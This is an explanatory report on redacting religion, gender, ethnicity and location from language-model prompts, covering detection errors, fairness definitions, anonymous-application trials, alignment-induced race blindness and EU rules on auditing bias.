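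The relevance of a personal detail is hardest to judge when the question gives no hint of it. "Which clinics are near me?" depends on location, but "What help can I get?" may or may not. Sometimes only an expert would know. A redactor unfamiliar with immigration law might delete a user's religion from a question about asylum, even though it could be the basis of the claim. Ponomarenko and colleagues found real questions so hard to label that they wrote their own for 100 of the 150 Reddit posts, to make clear which details were relevant. Accuracy on the questions people really ask may therefore be lower than they reported.

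Human judgement is a less certain standard when nobody specifies what the text is for. In *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to redact documents and compared their choices with the researchers' labels. The participants agreed with the labels for 89.4 per cent of the details that should always be hidden, but for only 47.7 per cent of those that depended on context. They may have agreed much less than the students in PII-Bench because they were judging privacy rather than relevance to a question. An organisation that uses selective redaction would benefit from specifying the purpose first, for example by listing what a recruiter needs from a CV.

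### Uneven detection

If a tool misses some groups' details more often than others', redaction can itself create unequal treatment. Suppose a model interviews 50 per cent of applicants whose CVs don't mention religion and 40 per cent of those whose CVs do, whatever the religion. Without redaction, Christians and Sikhs who mention their faith have the same 40 per cent chance. Now suppose a tool removes 95 per cent of the mentions of Christianity and 70 per cent of the mentions of Sikhism:

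Christians: 0.95 × 50% + 0.05 × 40% = 49.5%

Sikhs: 0.70 × 50% + 0.30 × 40% = 47%

Both groups are better off than before, but they now differ by 2.5 points. These figures are invented, and the real gap would depend on how unevenly the tool works and how strongly the model reacts to religion.

A user can get a better answer when a redaction tool misses a detail. If the tool removes "Edinburgh" but not the name of a small Highland village, someone in the village may get a correct answer about Scottish benefits while someone in Edinburgh gets a generic one. A tool can also remove too much, for instance by treating the first name Christian as a religion.

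In Agyemang and colleagues' test documents, redaction caught every email address and phone number but missed 6 per cent of addresses, 12 per cent of people's names and 26 per cent of organisations' names. Organisations were hardest to detect when their names resembled ordinary words. Many congregations and local party groups have such names, so a tool with this weakness could leave in a good deal of information about religion and politics.

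These figures don't show whether the tool missed some ethnic groups' names more often than others', because the researchers broke down the errors by type of detail, not by group. Results from Saha and colleagues give some reason to expect that it did. Their detection models scored about 0.95 on German emails and legal documents, for which they had many labelled examples, but lower on medical notes, for which they had few. They identify the supply and quality of labelled data as one of the main limits on performance. If that also applies within a type of detail, tools will tend to miss names, places and faiths that are rare in their training data, often those of minorities.

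Some redaction failures are easy to fix once found. Agyemang and colleagues' tool at first missed 80 per cent of employee numbers, but it missed none after they added a single pattern for the numbers' format. Names and faiths don't follow a fixed format, so a tool would need more varied training examples or longer lists to catch them.

An organisation can check for uneven detection with counterfactual pairs, which researchers also use to check models for bias. It would put names, places of worship and towns associated with different groups into otherwise identical sentences, run the redaction tool on them and compare how often it misses each group's details. It should also count how often the tool removes words it should have kept, since those errors make answers worse and may also be more common for some groups.

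## Fairness theory and trials of anonymous applications

Removing religion from a CV can keep the model from seeing it, but that doesn't guarantee a fair decision. The claim that it does, fairness through unawareness, rests on two premises:

1. A decider cannot use an attribute it cannot see.
2. A decision that does not use an attribute is fair with respect to that attribute.

If both premises are true, hiding the attribute is enough. Organisations sometimes rely on this reasoning when accused of discrimination. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Apple Card, a credit card that offered some wives much lower limits than their husbands. Goldman Sachs, the bank that managed the card, replied that it did not base decisions on factors like gender, which would settle the matter only if both premises hold.

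### Whether hiding an attribute prevents its use

Unawareness is easiest to achieve with tabular data. A lender can delete the gender column so that its model cannot read gender directly. Anthis and colleagues argue that nobody can do the equivalent for a large language model. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text in which people's attributes appear throughout, and they publish too little about that text for outsiders to check its contents.

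Removing the attributes would also damage the text. In the researchers' example, Alice has an easy time on a trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal. Deleting "Portugal" makes the sentence ungrammatical. Replacing it with "a country" fixes the grammar, but readers can no longer infer that Alice probably went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese. Less obvious cues are even harder to remove. For example, people of lower social status tend to use first-person pronouns more, and a dialect can reveal where its speaker comes from.

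Much of this argument concerns training data, which redacting a prompt doesn't change. A model may have learned to associate a religion with violence, but it can't apply that association to a message with no cue to the writer's religion. A stated attribute can also be removed from many prompts without harm, as when a tenant asking about a deposit mentions being Catholic. The point about subtle cues does apply to prompts, because the languages, hobbies and volunteering listed on a CV can reveal what a redactor has deleted. The first premise is true, but redaction often fails to hide the attribute.

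One reply is that redaction doesn't have to be complete to be worthwhile. Bias is a matter of degree, and Anthis and colleagues leave open how far real systems could satisfy measures of fairness. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, offers some evidence for this reply. Rozado had 20 models choose between a man and a woman for benefits such as a promotion, a mortgage or asylum. The models saw every pair of documents twice, with the genders swapped the second time, so the documents' content favoured neither sex.

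The models chose the woman 56.4 per cent of the time. When Rozado deleted the gender field but left the names, the figure fell to 54.1 per cent. An even split would be 50 per cent, so the deletion removed a little over a third of the imbalance. In a similar test of ethnicity, the models chose white candidates very slightly less often than others, and this difference disappeared without the ethnicity field, even though the names remained.

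Presentation order affected the models' choices more than the candidates' gender did. In the gender experiment, the models chose the candidate presented first 57.2 per cent of the time, and redaction would not change this preference.

### Whether not using an attribute is enough

The premise that a decision is fair if it doesn't use the attribute can fail even when redaction works perfectly. Suppose a lender never learns applicants' religion. It approves 70 per cent of applications from the north of a country and 40 per cent of those from the south. Of the applicants in religious group A, 80 per cent live in the north, compared with 20 per cent of those in group B. The approval rates are then:

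Group A: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%

Group B: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%

Within each region, the lender treats both religious groups alike, yet the groups' overall approval rates differ by 18 percentage points. This gap is the difference in the share of each group that lives in the north multiplied by the difference between the regions' approval rates, or (0.8 − 0.2) × (70 − 40). It disappears only if the same share of each group lives in the north or the lender approves applicants from both regions at the same rate.

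Whether the gap is unfair depends on the reason for the regional difference. If southern houses flood more often, the lender may have a good reason to approve fewer loans there. If a manager chose the regional rule because of who lives in the south, the rule is religious discrimination. Some cases are harder to judge, such as when southerners have lower incomes because of past discrimination against group B. Fairness through unawareness doesn't distinguish between these cases, because the lender doesn't see anyone's religion in any of them.

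The lender could redact location as well. If nothing else in the applications differed between the regions, both groups would then have the same approval rate, but the lender would be ignoring flood risk.

### Counterfactual fairness and equal group rates

Two other definitions of fairness make it clearer what redaction can achieve. A decision is counterfactually fair if the same person would have received it as a member of a different group:

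Ŷ(a) = Ŷ(a′)

Here Ŷ(a) is the decision a person receives with attribute a, and Ŷ(a′) is the decision that person would have received with attribute a′. In the second case, everything the attribute influences changes too, so the definition is more demanding than a counterfactual-pair test, which changes only the stated attribute.

In the example, changing the word for an applicant's religion has no effect, because the lender never sees it. But if people tend to settle near others of their faith, a northerner from group A might well have lived in the south as a member of group B, and would then have had a lower chance of approval. By this standard the decision is unfair, unless one treats living in the south as a legitimate reason for refusal. Applying the standard requires knowing what causes what, and Anthis and colleagues point out that this is often hard to establish even for one task,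 let alone for a general-purpose model.

Equal group rates, or demographic parity, is simpler. It requires the same proportion of favourable decisions in each group:

P(approval | group A) = P(approval | group B)

The lender fails this test, with rates of 64 and 46 per cent. Passing it would not prove that the lender is fair, since it could approve the right number of people from each group and still choose them badly.

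Redaction serves counterfactual fairness better than it serves equal group rates. If it removes the only difference between two prompts, the model receives identical text for both people and has no basis for treating them differently. It achieves full counterfactual fairness only if nothing else that the attribute influenced affects the decision. Redaction is not designed to equalise group rates, and it may narrow the gap between groups if the model was penalising one of them, or widen it if the model was favouring a group that would otherwise do worse.

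Equal approval rates can also conflict with other measures that compare groups. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 30 of 100 in another. In both groups, a lender approves 80 per cent of those who would repay and 20 per cent of those who wouldn't. Its error rates are equal for the two groups, but it approves 56 people from the first and 38 from the second. Of the people it approves, 86 per cent in the first group repay and 63 per cent in the second. As Rozado notes, when groups differ in this way, no imperfect system can equalise both the rate of wrong approvals and the reliability of its approvals. Somebody has to decide which measure matters more, and redaction doesn't make that decision easier.

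### Anonymous CVs in France

Employers have tried hiding applicants' identities from human recruiters, and researchers have measured the effects on the groups this was meant to help. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) reports the best-known trial, which the French state employment agency ran in 2009 and 2010 to test whether anonymous CVs worked. A 2006 law had required French firms with more than 50 employees to use them, but the government never issued the regulations needed to enforce it.

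*Unintended effects of anonymous resumes*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, describes the design. The agency invited firms with more than 50 employees in eight French departments to take part, and 62 per cent agreed. Its staff chose suitable applicants for each vacancy. They removed the top part of the CVs, including name, age, gender, address and marital status, for a random selection of vacancies and sent complete CVs for the rest.

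The researchers counted applicants as minority candidates if they were born abroad, had immigrant parents or lived in an officially designated deprived neighbourhood. The trial therefore tested the effect of hiding location as well as origin, though it can't separate the two.

Anonymity harmed the minority candidates. With complete CVs, their interview rate was 2.4 percentage points below that of other candidates, and with anonymous CVs it was 13 points below. The gap in hiring also widened, by 3.7 points. The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, reported that minority candidates' chance of an interview fell from one in 10 to one in 22, while other candidates' chance rose from one in eight to one in six.

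Behaghel and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the firms that volunteered tended to be more willing to hire minority candidates already, and anonymity prevented them from favouring these candidates. The second is that anonymity removed the context for weaknesses in a CV. Minority applicants more often had employment gaps, and recruiters seem to have been more forgiving of a gap when they could see that the applicant came from a disadvantaged background.

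The French government abandoned the policy in 2015, partly because of these results. But the trial provides little evidence about the 38 per cent of firms that declined to take part. If they discriminated more, making anonymity compulsory might have helped their applicants, which is why J-PAL calls for more research on compulsory schemes.

### Hidden criminal records in the United States

Hiding one fact can also lead recruiters to guess it from another. "Ban the Box" laws stop US employers from asking about criminal convictions on application forms. Supporters expected them to help Black men in particular, who are more likely to have a record. Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested this by sending about 15,000 online applications from invented young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after the laws took effect.

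The applications came in pairs, one with a typically Black name and one with a typically white name, for entry-level jobs mostly in shops and restaurants. The researchers randomly varied whether each man had a felony conviction, whether he had a one-year gap in employment, and whether he had a high school diploma or a GED (an equivalency certificate for people who did not finish school). The table, based on figures in J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, gives callback rates at companies that had to remove the question.

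| Applicants | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| White | 11.5% | 14.8% |
| Black | 10.7% | 10.4% |
| Gap | 0.8 points | 4.4 points |

Employers that asked about criminal records called back 13.4 per cent of applicants without a record and 8.2 per cent of those with one. Removing the question helped white applicants with records a great deal and Black applicants with records much less. Black applicants without records were worse off, because they could no longer show that they had none.

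Agan and Starr conclude that employers used race to guess who had a criminal record, and that they greatly overestimated the difference between the races. Holding a GED made no difference to callbacks, even though in real data it predicts a record much better than race does. This supports the idea that stereotypes mattered more than statistics.

In a research brief on the same experiment, Agan and Starr say that Ban the Box is counterproductive for reducing racial disparities if used alone. They suggest combining it with better enforcement of discrimination law or with tax credits for hiring people with criminal records. Employers could also hide names along with records, but according to J-PAL, nobody had tested this in the United States.

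### Trials in which anonymity helped

IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination* reviews trials in six countries and finds that in most of them, minority candidates were as likely to get an interview as comparable majority candidates once applications were anonymous.

Anonymity helped in one trial, held in the local administration of Gothenburg, Sweden, from 2004 to 2006. Some districts used anonymous applications, and another served as a control. Anonymity improved women's chances of an interview, and more of them received job offers as a result. Migrants did not get the same benefit in job offers, possibly because discrimination against them moved to the interview, where anonymity ends. The districts may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a trial that randomly assigns vacancies.

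At a European research institution, by contrast, anonymity lowered women's chances because it stopped recruiters from favouring them. In Germany, results varied among the eight participating organisations. IZA World of Labor attributes these differences to how each employer treated candidates beforehand. Anonymity helps minority candidates where employers discriminate against them, harms them where employers favour them, and changes little where employers already treat everyone equally.

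The German organisations found that blacking out details on completed applications was slow, costly and prone to error, while a standard form with no fields for those details worked well. An employer who screens applications with a language model could also use such a form, and would then have much less to redact.

### What carries over to language models

The effect of anonymous applications depends on how employers already treat candidates, and the effect of redaction almost certainly depends on a model's existing bias in the same way, because redaction hides the attribute the model is responding to. If a model penalises Muslim applicants, hiding their religion should help them, and if it favours them, hiding it should remove that advantage. Models can be biased in either direction. In the hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks, models favoured Black and female candidates, so hiding race and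 gender would probably have reduced those candidates' interview rates, as anonymous applications did for minority candidates in France.

Redacting a CV can also remove context that a model could use. A two-year gap looks different if the applicant spent those years fleeing a war, and deleting the country of origin may delete the explanation. A recruiter might ask about the gap, but a model that scores a thousand CVs usually can't.

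It is less certain that a model would use one attribute to guess another, as the US employers did. The prompts in Agarwal and colleagues' mortgage experiment omitted applicants' credit scores, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood. A direct test would copy Agan and Starr's design by giving a model matched applications with and without criminal records, then removing the records from all of them.

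The problem of volunteers applies differently to language models, because French firms chose whether to join the trial but a researcher can test any available model. An employer can also measure a model's bias before deciding whether to redact, by running thousands of counterfactual pairs in an afternoon. A human recruiter wouldn't review that many, and would probably change their answers if they noticed the pattern.

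The sizes of the effects measured among French recruiters in 2009 give no indication of how many points a current model would add to or take from an applicant's chances.

### A model that overlooks race

Some researchers think that training models to avoid bias can produce a harmful kind of unawareness. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the further training that makes a model more helpful and less harmful. They used 9,232 prompts of two kinds. Explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement linking "black" to something negative, such as a revolver. Implicit prompts asked the model to match "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet".

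| Type of prompt | Unbiased result | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees with the negative link | 0% | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit: matches "black" with the negative word | 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Alignment almost eliminated the openly biased answers but made the word associations much more one-sided. When the researchers replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model made the biased match only 38.5 per cent of the time, apparently because the prompt was then clearly about people.

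To find out why, they looked inside the smaller Llama 3 8B. They took its activations for "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts and inserted them into a question asking whether a blank referred to race or colour. They then calculated:

race blindness = rise in probability of "color" − rise in probability of "race"

The aligned model scored 0.188, which means it represented the words more as colours, while the unaligned model scored −0.022. With names, the aligned model scored −0.345, which indicates race. The researchers theorise that the safeguards from alignment respond to race, so they have no effect when the model represents the words as colours.

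They tested this theory by making the small model more aware of race. Inserting activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" reduced the share of biased matches from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent. Training the model on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" referred to race reduced it to 42.4 per cent. The training also reduced bias on explicit prompts, although some versions left the model unable to give a clear answer to about one question in six.

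These results suggest that partial redaction carries a risk. If a prompt says "I am Muslim" and mentions a mosque, deleting only the statement might leave a cue strong enough to affect the answer but too weak to trigger the model's safeguards. This is speculation, because Sun and colleagues did not redact anything. They tested one family of models on words with two meanings, and they counted matching the colour black with "guilty" as biased because a reader could plausibly take the match as racial. Making that match is very different from rejecting a Black applicant.

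Karvonen and Marks, however, reduced bias in hiring by suppressing models' internal representation of race, which is nearly the opposite of what Sun and colleagues did. In Rozado's experiment, deleting the ethnicity field but leaving the names eliminated the small difference between groups. Whether awareness of a group increases or reduces bias seems to depend on the model and the task.

### When fairness requires noticing a difference

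A model can also be unfair by treating people the same. Wang and colleagues, who built the benchmark on when models should distinguish between groups, give the example of the US military draft, which applies to men but not women. They tested ten models and warn that existing methods of reducing bias may backfire when the right answer depends on the group.

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models do poorly on such questions because they fall back on equal treatment when they have to identify relevant differences and reach a decision in one step, even though they can recognise those differences. The researchers had models identify the relevant group differences first and then decide, which worked significantly better in tests of ten models on four benchmarks.

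Redacting the group would make the first of those steps impossible. Suppose a university uses a model to review attendance records, and one student misses a class every Friday at midday. If the record says that the student attends Friday prayers, the model can suggest another class. Without the student's religion, the record shows only unexplained absences, much as the French recruiters saw unexplained gaps in employment. Selective redaction would avoid this only if the redactor recognised that religion was relevant.

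### Why audits need the attribute

Redaction also makes it harder to check whether decisions are fair. An auditor who has only the lender's redacted records can calculate approval rates of 70 per cent in the north and 40 per cent in the south, but can't discover that the rates for the two religious groups are 64 and 46 per cent. Rozado therefore recommends hiding demographic details from the model while monitoring the results for each group.

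Counterfactual pairs avoid part of this problem because the applicants can be fictional. An auditor can write "Christian" in one copy of a CV and "Hindu" in another without asking anyone about their faith. But this shows only how the model reacts to the words, and measuring what happens to real Christian and Hindu applicants still requires knowing their religion.

The EU's GDPR restricts the use of data on religion and political opinions. The EU's AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias, and a 2026 amendment widened it. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), replaces the old rule, Article 10(5), with Article 4a. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

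The old exception covered only providers (roughly, the developers) of high-risk systems, a category that includes many systems for hiring and credit. Article 4a also covers deployers, the organisations that use the systems, as well as AI systems and models that are not high-risk. An employer that uses someone else's model to screen CVs can therefore rely on it. These newly included organisations can do so only if the bias is likely to affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. Article 4a permits them to look for bias but does not require them to.

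Using the data must be strictly necessary, and the organisation must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data by technical means and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people who have a duty of confidentiality can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
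- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The first condition means an organisation should try counterfactual pairs with invented applicants before it uses anyone's real religion. Location is not one of the GDPR's special categories of data, so an audit that compares regions doesn't need this exception, though ordinary data protection rules still apply.

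*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, criticises the amendment for weakening or complicating the safeguards on sensitive data. The wording gives little support to the claim that the conditions themselves are weaker, because all six apply to everyone who uses the exception. But many more organisations may now hold data on people's religion or politics, and each could lose or misuse it.

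### Keeping the attribute away from the model

An organisation can hide an attribute from the model and still let an auditor use it. For a lender, the procedure might be:

1. Ask applicants for their religion on a separate form, explain the purpose, and store the answers under random codes.
2. Redact the applications and give them to the model without the separate forms.
3. Save each decision under the applicant's code.
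4. Have an authorised auditor match the decisions to the answers and calculate approval rates for each group.
5. Report only the totals, correct any bias, and delete the answers on religion.

The ban on sharing data with other parties seems to make it difficult to send the matched records to an outside firm. The firm could instead write the analysis program and have the lender's authorised staff run it.

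The auditor should also compare groups within each region. In the example, northerners have an approval rate of 70 per cent whatever their religion, and southerners 40 per cent. The auditor can therefore tell that the gap between religious groups comes from the regional difference, and that redacting religion more thoroughly would not reduce it. The lender then has to justify the regional difference or change it.

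Gaps between religious groups are harder to measure when the groups are small. With 200 applicants from each religion, a measured gap of 18 points has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. With 20 from each, the margin is about 30 points, so the same gap could easily be due to chance. Some applicants will also decline to state their religion, and those who expect discrimination may be the most likely to decline.
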